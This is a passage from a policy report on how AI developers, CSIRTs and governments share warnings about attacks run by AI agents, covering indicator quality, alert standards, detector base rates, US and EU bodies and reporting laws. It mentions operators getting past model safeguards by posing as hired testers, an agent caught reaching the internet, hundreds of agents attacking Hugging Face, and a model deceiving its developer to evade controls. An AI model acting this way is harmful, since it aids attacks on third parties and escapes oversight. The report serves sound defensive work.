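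So far, AI agents have not given attackers new techniques. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), sent out on December 1, states that the frameworks do not change attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures or the vulnerabilities they target. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) similarly describes six groups using the tool to do their existing work faster. CISA adds that attackers now try a greater variety of routes, so a warning about one route covers less of an attack than it used to.

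Attackers can easily change the indicators at the bottom of the pyramid, such as network addresses, but many don't bother, so these indicators have also lasted longer than the theory suggests. CrowdStrike linked all the South Korean attacks it studied to a single address, and several servers that JPCERT/CC listed in Japan stayed in use for weeks.

### The FBI's 102 addresses

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (December 5, 2026) can be used to test the ranking because it contains both 102 internet addresses and descriptions of methods.

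The FBI's advice to check the addresses before blocking them is hard to follow because its list, unlike the one JPCERT/CC published in October, has no dates for individual addresses. A company that finds one of the 102 addresses in its logs for November 3 can't tell whether an attacker controlled it that day or a cloud company had already given it to somebody else. The FBI also doesn't mark which addresses belonged to ARTEX and which to other frameworks.

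The list also covers few of the servers that attackers may be using. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported 1,465 computers with exposed ARTEX consoles in early November, and Arete's *ARTEX Pentesting Platform Abused by Cybercriminals* reported about 4,100 addresses that may host the tool. Even if all 102 addresses on the FBI's list ran ARTEX, they would equal only 7% of the first count and 2.5% of the second. The comparison is rough because not all of those consoles belong to attackers. Still, an organization that blocks the whole list shouldn't assume it has blocked most attackers.

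Some attacks would still get past the block. The FBI found scripts on the attackers' servers that sent password guesses through proxies, computers that relay other people's traffic. The victim's logs would show the proxy's address, which may not be on the list.

The addresses are more useful for searching old logs than for blocking, and the search can also include neighboring addresses. Fourteen of the 102 differ from another listed address only in the last number, and four of those are in the same block. They may be this close because they share an attacker, but it could equally be because they share a hosting company. Still, searching for neighbors takes little effort, and one attack in Japan did come from the neighbor of a published address.

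Descriptions of the attackers' methods will probably stay useful for longer. Staff can look for probing of ADFS, a Microsoft login service, for bulk requests to Oracle's personnel software, and for automated browsers working through login pages. In one example from the FBI's November alert, attackers listed the Windows computers that lacked a particular security product. A defender can make the same list first and protect those machines.

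Signs in the middle of the pyramid are less dependable. According to the FBI, attackers may change their programs' labels after the first reconnaissance, using reassuring words like "authorized" or "security-scan". A search for "artex" will therefore mostly find the early stages of an attack, or careless attackers. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* mentions more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds. Few people could keep that up, but an ordinary script could, so speed needs to be combined with another sign. Huntress found such a sign in leaked "intent IDs", apparently labels from the framework's own task list.

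CISA's alert recommends watching for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic, but it contains no addresses or fingerprints. A small company may have nobody who can turn that advice into a search, but it could check a list of addresses in an afternoon. A good warning therefore includes both the advice and the list.

### A proposed standard for alerts

Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed a common standard in May 2026, before any of these alerts existed. They had found that AI companies' reports named products without the model version, seldom included indicators and could appear long after the attack. Their standard is mainly for AI developers and other companies that provide the services agents run on.

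Companies first need shared definitions of terms such as "AI agent" and "degree of attack automation". For example, they would have to agree on whether the human work of building an attack framework counts when they calculate how much of an attack was automated. Otherwise, nobody can compare one company's percentage with another's, which was the problem with Anthropic's figure for GTG-1002.

Each alert would give the basics that NIST, the US standards institute, recommends for any threat bulletin, including the affected platforms, the severity and ways to limit the damage. It would then add details specific to agents:

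- The exact model and version would help others develop ways to recognize that model's activity.
- A description of the orchestration would cover the framework, any groups of cooperating agents and how the attackers got around the model's safeguards.
- The degree of automation would show how much people still did. In the ARTEX attacks, ThreatRoundup reports, people still picked the targets and supervised the runs.
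- TTPs and the agent's tools would take priority over addresses and fingerprints. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect tools to be fairly durable signs, because few tools suit any given task and an agent inside a victim's network has to work with what it finds there.

The alerts would be public and timely, with one version for people and another for computers, and the sender would also notify affected parties directly. The proposal sets no deadline and instead refers to the customs for disclosing software flaws, under which a researcher usually tells the manufacturer first and publishes later. That works well for a flaw attackers may not know about, but during an attack every day of delay exposes more victims.

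Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect to amend the standard often because the basic concepts are still unsettled. They think chains of behavior could identify agents, but that researchers can't yet describe such chains reliably enough to share them. They are also unsure whether companies would adopt the standard, apply it unevenly or ignore it. They would let an industry group write the first version because that would be faster, though they concede that such groups have limited reach and have not yet earned trust worldwide.

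The proposal also combines facts that a sender learns at very different speeds. A developer can report the target, dates and methods within hours, but may need weeks to work out how much of the attack was automated, which matters more to policymakers than to a victim. Publishing how the attackers got around the safeguards could also help others copy them. Sending a short first alert, with a fuller version for selected recipients, would largely avoid both problems.

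### Alerts that computers can read

Copying 102 addresses into a search tool by hand is slow and error-prone. The FBI puts brackets around the last dot in each address, a common precaution against opening it by accident, so a program has to remove them before it can search. In its November alert, the FBI also gives the catalogue number of one attack method as T11558.003, with an extra 1. A person would understand the typo, but a program searching for T1558.003 would find no match.

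STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format for exchanging this kind of information, divides an alert into small records, each with its own identifier. The record for a suspicious address contains a search pattern and the date from which it applies, and can include an expiry date, a TLP label and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Other records describe tools, methods or campaigns. Links between records let software trace an address to the framework that used it, and then to the methods to look for. If the sender discovers a mistake, it can revoke the record or issue a new version under the same identifier.

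TAXII is a protocol for moving STIX records between computers. A CSIRT might run a TAXII server with one collection of records for banks and another for everyone. A bank's software checks the server for new records every few minutes, so the bank can start searching before anyone has opened an email.

MISP is an open-source platform on which many CSIRTs store and exchange indicators. An analyst groups related items into an "event", sets how widely it may be shared and marks the items that are reliable enough for automatic detection. Other organizations' MISP servers can then copy the event, and their analysts can report that they have also seen an item or that it was a false alarm. MISP can also compare new items with lists of well-known harmless addresses, which helps prevent one careless entry from leading hundreds of organizations to block a public service.

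Attackers can cause such errors on purpose. In one case Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention, attackers fed the domain names of legitimate security companies into researchers' honeypots, and other security teams then blocked those domains. A faster exchange also spreads planted indicators faster, so somebody still has to check indicators before they enter it.

These systems also describe addresses better than AI agents. STIX 2.1 has no built-in record type for a language model or a prompt, although its users can define extensions. Until developers agree on an extension, some may list the model as a tool and others may mention it only in a note, so a CSIRT searching for every attack that used the same model would miss some.

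### An example

Everything in the following alert is invented, including the developer and its model, Example-4. The internet address comes from a range reserved for examples.

| Part | Full version for national CSIRTs (TLP:AMBER) | Public version (TLP:CLEAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | March 12, 14:00 UTC, version 1 | March 14, 14:00 UTC, version 1 |
| Summary | Three accounts, now closed, used our model to attack remote-access portals at 40 freight companies (list attached) | Attackers are using an AI agent to break into remote-access portals at freight companies |
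| Confidence | High that the attacks are real, because one company has confirmed a break-in. Low that three more succeeded, because we have only the agent's output to go on | High that the attacks are real. We don't yet know how many succeeded |
| Model | Example-4, version of February 2, through our paid service | Example-4 |
| Orchestration | An open-source framework with one planning agent and six others. The operator posed as a hired tester (wording attached) | An open-source attack framework |
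| Automation | A person chose the targets and approved each theft. The agent chose about 2,900 of 3,000 commands | A person chooses the targets, and the agent does most of the rest |
| Methods | Tries leaked passwords, creates an administrator account within 60 seconds of getting in, turns off security software and copies the customer database | The same |
| Address | 203.0.113.40, active March 8 to 12. Please don't publish before March 14 | 203.0.113.40, active March 8 to 12 |
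| Action | Warn the listed companies today, and tell us about others with the same signs | Search your logs from March 8, change leaked passwords and report any match to your national CSIRT |
| Next update | March 13, 14:00 UTC | March 17, 14:00 UTC |

The AMBER label lets the CSIRT warn the freight companies it serves. Even the full version leaves out the account holders' names, because a company can defend itself without them and personal data raises legal questions. The public version also omits the targets and the wording that got past the safeguards. It keeps the methods so that readers know what signs to search for.

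### Why most alarms are false

Before a developer can write such an alert, it has to find the attack among its ordinary traffic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its customers run 50 million sessions a day, of which 50 are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A first review of the flagged sessions keeps 95% of the real cases and 0.1% of the false ones. A second, slower review keeps 90% of the remaining real cases and 2% of the remaining false ones.

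| After this stage | Malicious sessions | Harmless sessions | Chance that a remaining session is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 50 | 49,999,950 | 0.0001% |
| Detector | 45 | About 50,000 | 0.09% |
| First review | About 43 | About 50 | 46% |
| Second review | About 38 | About 1 | 97% |

Only about one in 1,100 of the detector's flags is real, because harmless sessions outnumber malicious ones by a million to one. If *b* is the share of sessions that are malicious, *s* the share of malicious sessions that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it flags, the chance that a flag is real is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is this small, reducing *f* helps far more than raising *s*. Catching every attack would add five real flags and leave all 50,000 false ones, while halving *f* would remove 25,000 false flags.

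People couldn't do the first review. At five minutes per flag, it would take about 4,170 hours a day, or more than 500 people on eight-hour shifts. Software would have to do most of it, and its assumed error rate is probably too low, because sessions that the detector wrongly flags, such as those of hired testers, are likely to get through the review too. If the review let through 1% of the false flags, about 500 would remain alongside the 43 real cases, and the chance that any remaining flag was real would fall to 8%.

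Counting flags per account helps with some of these errors. Suppose every account runs ten sessions a day, so there are five million accounts, and the 50 malicious sessions come from five of them. If the detector's mistakes were random, fewer than one innocent account a day would collect three or more flags, while all five malicious accounts almost certainly would. But the detector would also repeatedly flag the account of a hired tester. The developer could settle such a case by asking the tester for the contract or asking the target whether it had ordered a test.

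### How sure is sure enough?

The fewer people who have to act on a warning, the less sure its sender needs to be. If recipients pay to check the warning whether or not it is true, it is worth sending when the probability that it is true exceeds the total cost of checking divided by the money saved if it is true. In the next table, whose figures are also invented, each recipient spends €500 searching its logs and each prevented theft saves €200,000.

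| Warning | Recipients | Total cost | Thefts prevented if true | Saving if true | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice | 1 | €500 | 1 | €200,000 | 0.25% |
| CSIRT alert to one sector | 500 | €250,000 | 10 | €2 million | 12.5% |
| Public alert | 4,000 | €2 million | 15 | €3 million | 67% |

On these figures, a raw flag from the detector, at 0.09%, doesn't justify even a private notice. A case that survives the first review, at 46%, easily justifies one. It could also support an alert to one sector if the developer had reason to think other companies there were targets. A public alert should wait for the second review.

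Real thresholds should be higher, because false alarms also make recipients trust the sender less. They also depend on what recipients have to do. Searching old logs harms nobody, but blocking an address can cut off customers, and shutting down a system can stop a business. So the same alert may justify searching logs right away, but shutting down a system only after the search finds something.

A developer can send a private notice on fairly weak evidence if it phrases the notice as a request to check. "Our records suggest a login to your server on Tuesday; can you confirm it?" is reasonable even though the agent may have invented the login, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. The developer also learns from the reply whether its other suspicions are sound. Before alerting a whole sector, a CSIRT should have two independent pieces of evidence, such as the developer's logs and a victim's. A public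 alert should normally be based on at least one confirmed victim and give readers something specific to do.

A CSIRT can reasonably relax these rules when waiting is dangerous, as JPCERT/CC did with its tentative first alert on October 8. Attribution can nearly always wait, since a company can change a stolen password without knowing who stole it.

The sender should state its confidence in each important claim, because readers may otherwise take the whole alert as equally certain. In one copy of the FBI's November alert, the attack on ConnectWise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but the text that the news site Hays Post reprinted on November 19 mentions only attempted sign-ins. The FBI may have corrected the alert between the two versions. A ConnectWise customer reading the first would need to look for an intruder, while one reading the second might only need to check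 that the login failed. With a version number and a note of what had changed, customers would have known which to do.

### What a public alert teaches attackers

An ARTEX user who learns from a public alert that the FBI looks for the word "artex" can remove the word in a minute. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that agents may read alerts themselves and adapt, so an alert would be fully useful only for a short time. They also point out that once somebody adds a honeypot test to a popular framework, everyone who uses the framework has the test. A trick for avoiding the signs published in alerts could spread the same way.

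In most cases, the reasons to publish are stronger. Many small organizations belong to no sharing group and would otherwise hear nothing. Publication also doesn't help attackers erase traces of past attacks if the victim kept its logs where they couldn't reach them. A search of September's records for "artex" works just as well if every attacker renamed the tool in December. Some won't rename it, because people don't always update free tools they've downloaded.

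A public warning should leave out the developer's own detection methods. If the developer finds attackers by a phrase that recurs in their prompts, publishing the phrase would tell them what to avoid. It wouldn't help victims, who never see the prompts and so can't search them for the phrase. The developer can share the phrase privately with other developers, who may find the same attackers among their own customers.

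Deciding whether to publish an address is harder when investigators are still watching the server behind it. Publishing it may prompt the attackers to leave before the investigators have identified every victim, but keeping it secret leaves other organizations exposed. The sample alert sets a two-day delay and a fixed end date. Meanwhile, the CSIRT can privately give the address to likely targets, who can block it at once.

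## Through which bodies do developers and governments share now?

A developer that finds an attack in its logs can report it to the US government through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a CISA program in which agencies and companies plan together and exchange information. The White House created more bodies in 2026, and AI companies have begun sharing information with each other, but these newer arrangements deal mainly with software flaws, policy or lessons from past incidents. Of these arrangements, only the JCDC was built to turn a developer's report of a current attack into a warning for possible victims.

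None of these bodies can force a company to share anything.

| Body | Who takes part | What they share | Who receives it | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC | CISA, other agencies, companies | Attacks, suspicious activity, flaws | CISA, which can pass it on | A playbook for AI incidents |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, Pentagon, CISA, other agencies, mostly unnamed companies | Software flaws found with AI | The agencies, then software makers and users | Has begun taking in flaws; no figures |
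| Super Intelligence Force | Senior officials, who consult companies | Policy proposals | The president and his chief of staff | Talks on reporting |
| ANCHOR-CI | Homeland Security, CISA, infrastructure operators | Advice and security concerns | Homeland Security and CISA | A framework for councils |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Flaws, threats, worrying capabilities | Other members | A sharing agreement |
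| SAFE | More than 120 technology organizations back it | Incidents and near misses | Not yet settled | A draft proposal |

### CISA's playbook for AI incidents

CISA published the JCDC's guide for AI companies, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, in January 2025. Two exercises in 2024 helped shape it. In June, officials and companies met at a Microsoft office in Virginia to rehearse their response to an AI security incident. In September, they met at Scale AI in San Francisco and worked through an invented incident in the financial sector. Both took place at least a year before Anthropic detected GTG-1002, so participants had no large agent-driven campaign to learn from.

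In ordinary times, CISA wants its partners to report malicious activity they have noticed and to share trends, assessments and reports they are about to publish. An advance copy of a report gives the agency time to prepare its own advice. With a draft of Anthropic's November 2025 report, for example, CISA could have published things to search for on the day the report came out.

For an incident or a flaw, partners use a longer checklist with nine headings. It covers whether the information came directly or through another organization, and whether the sender has confirmed that the activity is malicious. For each internet address, it includes what the attacker used the address for and when it was active, a detail missing from the FBI's December list.

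The checklist fits some agent-driven attacks awkwardly because it mostly covers attacks in which the AI system is the target. One heading covers the affected model's version, architecture and training data, and another covers the prompt that made an attack succeed. A developer could describe an attack framework under "adversary tooling", but the checklist has no item for how much of the attack the agent carried out. CISA accepts incomplete reports, so a developer can leave out whatever doesn't apply.

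Partners send the checklist by email or use CISA's encrypted web form, and companies outside the JCDC can write in too. CISA then combines the report with others, checks it, removes identifying details and adds what it already knows. Within the limits of the Traffic Light Protocol label, it can share the result with companies, other agencies, state and local governments, and foreign partners. It can also notify victims, publish an alert or work with others to disrupt the attacker's servers. The playbook's fact sheet asks partners to share "early and often" but sets no deadline for them or for CISA.

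A central recipient is most useful when two companies each have part of the evidence about the same incident. If Hugging Face had reported the OpenAI hostname it found in July 2026, and OpenAI had reported the break-in at its package store, CISA might have connected the two before the companies did. But at the time, OpenAI regarded the break-in as an internal problem.

It is unclear how often anyone has used the playbook. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public accounts of their incidents don't mention it, though that doesn't rule out private use. CISA said it would update the playbook periodically. Sensible additions would be a line for the degree of automation and one for the account or reseller through which the prompts arrived.

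### Gold Eagle handles flaws

In June 2026, President Trump ordered several agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models find. It opened in July as Gold Eagle. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that AI developers and providers of essential services are to share the flaws they discover and avoid duplicating each other's work.

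If a developer's model finds a flaw in a database program, the developer can send it to Gold Eagle, which checks that the flaw is real, merges duplicate reports and judges how urgent it is. It then discloses the flaw through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon platform that CISA also uses for flaws reported in the traditional way. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains this process and advises organizations to keep reporting active incidents through existing channels. The address of an ARTEX server should therefore go to the JCDC or the FBI.

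Some descriptions of Gold Eagle blur this distinction. In *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the White House promises defenders threat information as well as fixes. Otto (2026) describes a clearinghouse for AI cyber threat information in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*. A company that relied on these descriptions during an attack could lose time by contacting the wrong office.

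It was also unclear at first who ran Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI powered vulnerability coordination and remediation platform takes flight* says the president's order also makes the national cyber director and the head of the National Security Agency part of the clearinghouse. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at the launch that the administration had not named the agency in charge of daily operations or explained how it would protect sensitive data. Companies have good reason to ask about the data, because a collection of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to an attacker.

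The administration has also been vague about which companies are involved. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said they included developers of open-source AI models but didn't name any, according to Claims Journal. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part. Paul Hastings' *White House launches Gold Eagle AI driven cybersecurity vulnerability clearinghouse* adds that the same order encouraged developers to give the government early access to their models' capabilities, which could help officials look for flaws before attackers have comparable models.

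By mid-July Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but the White House gave no figures. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who thought the government had promised too much but saw some value in helping organizations decide what to patch first. It is unclear how much Gold Eagle contributed to that summer's record number of patches, because projects such as Anthropic's Glasswing were also finding flaws.

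Foreign CSIRTs have at least some connection to this work. Inside Privacy's *White House launches Gold Eagle AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* reports that CISA and the National Security Agency issued good-practice guidance on July 15 with JPCERT/CC and the British and Dutch NCSCs. Joint guidance can help these agencies handle reports in similar ways, but it doesn't show that Gold Eagle sends its findings to the foreign teams.

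### The task force and the councils

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The name follows his order five days earlier that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (Xinhua, *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts*, 2026). The order also affects anyone who filters government alerts by keyword. For example, a search of titles for "AI" would miss the FBI's December 5 alert, which has "Super Intelligence" in its title.

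Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. The other leaders Xinhua names are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is much wider than passing on warnings. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says its contacts are to include consumers and religious organizations as well as AI companies and infrastructure operators.

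The task force discussed attacks by AI agents at a meeting on November 12. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that members considered how to encourage infrastructure operators to describe attacks and flaws without fear of legal consequences. Michael also reported progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The story mentions no decision on either subject.

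The White House followed up on the first subject on December 7, when it told regulatory agencies to review their policies and encourage companies to share threat information voluntarily, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). A bank regulator could, for example, promise not to use a bank's early report as the basis for a fine. Whether such promises bring in more reports will depend on how much companies trust them. Some companies may hesitate to admit mistakes to a group that the FTC chairman helps lead, because the FTC can act against companies that protect customer data badly.

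The task force has more political authority than Gold Eagle because it reports directly to the president, but it doesn't appear to run the clearinghouse. The Pentagon has a role in both, since it helps manage Gold Eagle and its official Michael is vice chair of the task force. None of the four leaders Xinhua names is from the Treasury or the Department of Homeland Security, even though the Treasury houses Gold Eagle and Homeland Security houses CISA.

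By early July, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA had set up a separate arrangement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes an advisory framework with four types of council, meant to improve cooperation between government and industry. The framework draws on lessons from an earlier council for infrastructure operators.

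Councils can help people meet and agree in advance whom to call, but they are a poor way to deliver a warning about an attack that may take three hours. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop it was still unclear whether ANCHOR-CI would improve on the processes the administration scrapped in 2025. He also expects the government to eventually designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure. Developers might then sit on such councils alongside banks and power companies, which would at least give them contacts at the organizations their models may be used to attack.

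### Should CISA have a larger role?

CISA was missing when Trump announced the task force. Geller (2026) noted its absence the next day in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, and the agency was still missing from public discussion of the group in early November. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, experts told Geller (2026) that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA may have been advising the group privately. It also helps manage Gold Eagle, so the administration has not excluded it entirely from AI security.

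The critics mainly argue that CISA already knows the people who would have to act on a warning. Staff at a water utility are more likely to act on an alert if they have dealt with the sender before. Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, wanted the agency to work with AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators to find and fix the most serious flaws, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, said that CISA would normally explain to policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding.

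But Daniel said that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to do this. Smalley (2026) reports in *CISA head says agency must change quickly* that CISA lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration. In late June the government promised to fill about 600 jobs, and by September 9 about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. Axios reports that some experts have questioned the agency's effectiveness. These are reasons to give other agencies some of the work for now, although the administration's own cuts caused much of the shortage.

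The administration defends the new structure as faster and as a way to combine different agencies' abilities. The White House argues that Gold Eagle will use advanced AI to stay ahead of adversaries, avoid scanning the same software twice and tell defenders what to fix first. It also points out that the clearinghouse uses the government's existing powers and money. The Treasury can bring in banks, and the Pentagon has cyber expertise. But CISA takes part in Gold Eagle, so these arguments don't explain why it has no visible place in the task force. Part of the reason may be that most of the task force's subjects lie outside CISA's field.

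The critics have the better argument about warnings of current attacks. CISA can receive a developer's report, compare it with others and notify victims, and it published advice on agentic frameworks on December 1. The task force has shown no sign of doing such work. The White House is better placed to address companies' fears of regulators, as it tried to do on December 7, because CISA can't tell other agencies how to enforce their rules. Having the task force address those fears and CISA handle the reports would use the strengths of both.

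Staff changes make any sharing arrangement harder to use. In *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, Sabin (2026) reported upheaval in the administration's top cybersecurity posts in late November, just as attacks by AI agents were increasing. A developer that relies on one official's phone number may find that someone else now has the job, so it helps to have a staffed address like the JCDC's as well.

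### What AI companies share with each other

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit through which large AI developers cooperate on safety. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and capabilities of concern. A flaw might be a prompt that gets past several companies' safeguards. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

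Such an agreement could help when an attacker changes models, as in the campaign against the Mexican government. Anthropic could have sent OpenAI the wording of the prompts that Claude refused, and OpenAI could have searched for it. But companies can share information about an attack only after at least one of them has noticed it, and Anthropic seems to have learned of this one too late.

The agreement also covered few of the models used in the ARTEX attacks. The South Korean bank attacker used DeepSeek, GLM and Grok, whose developers were not members in March 2025. Because the agreement is between companies, a national CSIRT receives information shared under it only if a member chooses to pass it on.

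The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would have a much wider membership. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organizations led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed it on August 4, 2026. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) lists the draft principles. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, notify affected organizations promptly and analyze the causes together without assigning blame. An independent body would govern the exchange so that no single company could control its findings.

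The backers have invited others to help write SAFE's rules, so in August it was a plan with no track record. Its most useful feature is its attention to near misses. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Muncaster that an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other companies running similar systems need to know about it. He added that an agent's misbehavior often has no patch and no signature to search for, so the usual system for disclosing flaws doesn't suit it.

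In late May 2026, an OpenAI team caught an agent on the internet. A confidential report at that point could have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests eight weeks earlier than it did. It might also have led the UK's AISI to reconsider, before its July test, whether to give models internet access. But OpenAI would first have had to recognize the event as worth reporting, which is a problem for any voluntary scheme.

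SAFE's draft principles, as Muncaster describes them, name no government recipient. A national CSIRT could use the detection rules and guidance that SAFE hopes to publish, but it might not see the confidential reports behind them. The CSIRT could receive an alert sooner if SAFE's principles allowed it to forward a report, without the company's name, when outsiders were in danger. The planned AI-ISAC would probably brief the government more directly, but Cybersecurity Dive found no timeline for creating it.

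More than 100 companies and organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, also signed an open letter on August 27 calling for a surge in cyber defense. Otto reports that the signatories ask governments to coordinate across borders and pay to protect essential services that lack staff or money. They ask AI developers to give defenders access to models, training and funding, and to keep autonomous systems traceable. Traceability could help identify whose agent attacked a network, provided the attacker uses a commercial service. But the letter creates no place to send a warning, and the requests Otto describes don't include telling a CSIRT about attacks developers see in their own logs.

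## What must an AI developer report by law?

None of the main EU and US reporting laws clearly requires an AI developer to tell a national CSIRT that a customer has used its model to attack someone else. The victim often has to report the attack, and the maker of any product the attacker exploited may have to as well. Newer AI laws give developers their own reporting duties, but lawmakers designed these mainly for disasters, and the reports go to AI regulators or emergency planners.

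### Six laws and their deadlines

Four of the six laws in the table were in force at the end of 2026. New York's starts on January 1, 2027, and the US federal rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) has no start date yet.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does a national CSIRT get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS 2 Directive (EU) | Mostly medium and large organizations in listed sectors, such as health, energy and cloud services | An incident that significantly affects their own services | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a fuller one, then a final report within a month | National CSIRT or another authority | Yes |
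| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU | An actively exploited flaw in the product, or a severe incident affecting its security | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | A designated national CSIRT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Yes |
| AI Act (EU) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national AI authorities | Not required |
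| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); for the 24-hour notice, any appropriate authority | Not required |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Almost the same as California's | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, any appropriate authority | Not required |
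| CIRCIA (US) | Operators of critical infrastructure | A qualifying cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 for a payment | CISA | Yes, once in force |

NIS 2 takes effect through national laws, and most member states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them. Under the directive, the 72-hour notice includes any indicators of compromise the victim has, but the victim doesn't have to find out whether an AI agent was involved. If a victim reports to a regulator, the regulator must forward the notice to the CSIRT as soon as it arrives.

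The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties took effect on schedule on September 11, 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Most of the act applies only from December 2027 (Ravia and Hammer, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, 2026). The reporting duties can require an AI developer to contact a national cyber incident team (CSIRT), for example if criminals exploited a flaw in a coding agent that customers install on their computers. A trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards is harder to classify. According to the law firm Freshfields, a flaw is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A criminal who runs the agent on their own machine is the system's owner, so using the trick there may not meet this definition.

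The AI Act's reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice also accept specific deadlines: two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. Developers that haven't signed the code are bound only by the act's vaguer wording.

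CIRCIA's reporting rule has taken the longest to finalize. CISA proposed it in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. The final version went to the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The proposed rule would cover a broad range of owners and operators in 16 sectors, but the final rule could change who is covered, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026).

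### What counts as a critical safety incident

California and New York define the term in almost the same words, as the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* show. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
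- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward the billion. For a cyberattack to qualify, the model must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight". A criminal who picks the target and approves each theft arguably provides that oversight, so even a disastrous attack could fall outside both laws if a person supervised it closely.

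An analysis by the California Legislature lists an amendment that narrowed the state's definition of a reportable incident by limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm. The change spares developers from reporting every close call, but it also means most reports will arrive too late to warn the first victims.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the definition. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, yet a Cal OES official told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found it far from clear whether the attack would have triggered California's law, New York's law or a similar one passed by Illinois. Two weeks after the hearing, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen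 SB 53 after the hack*).

### An attack on a hospital abroad

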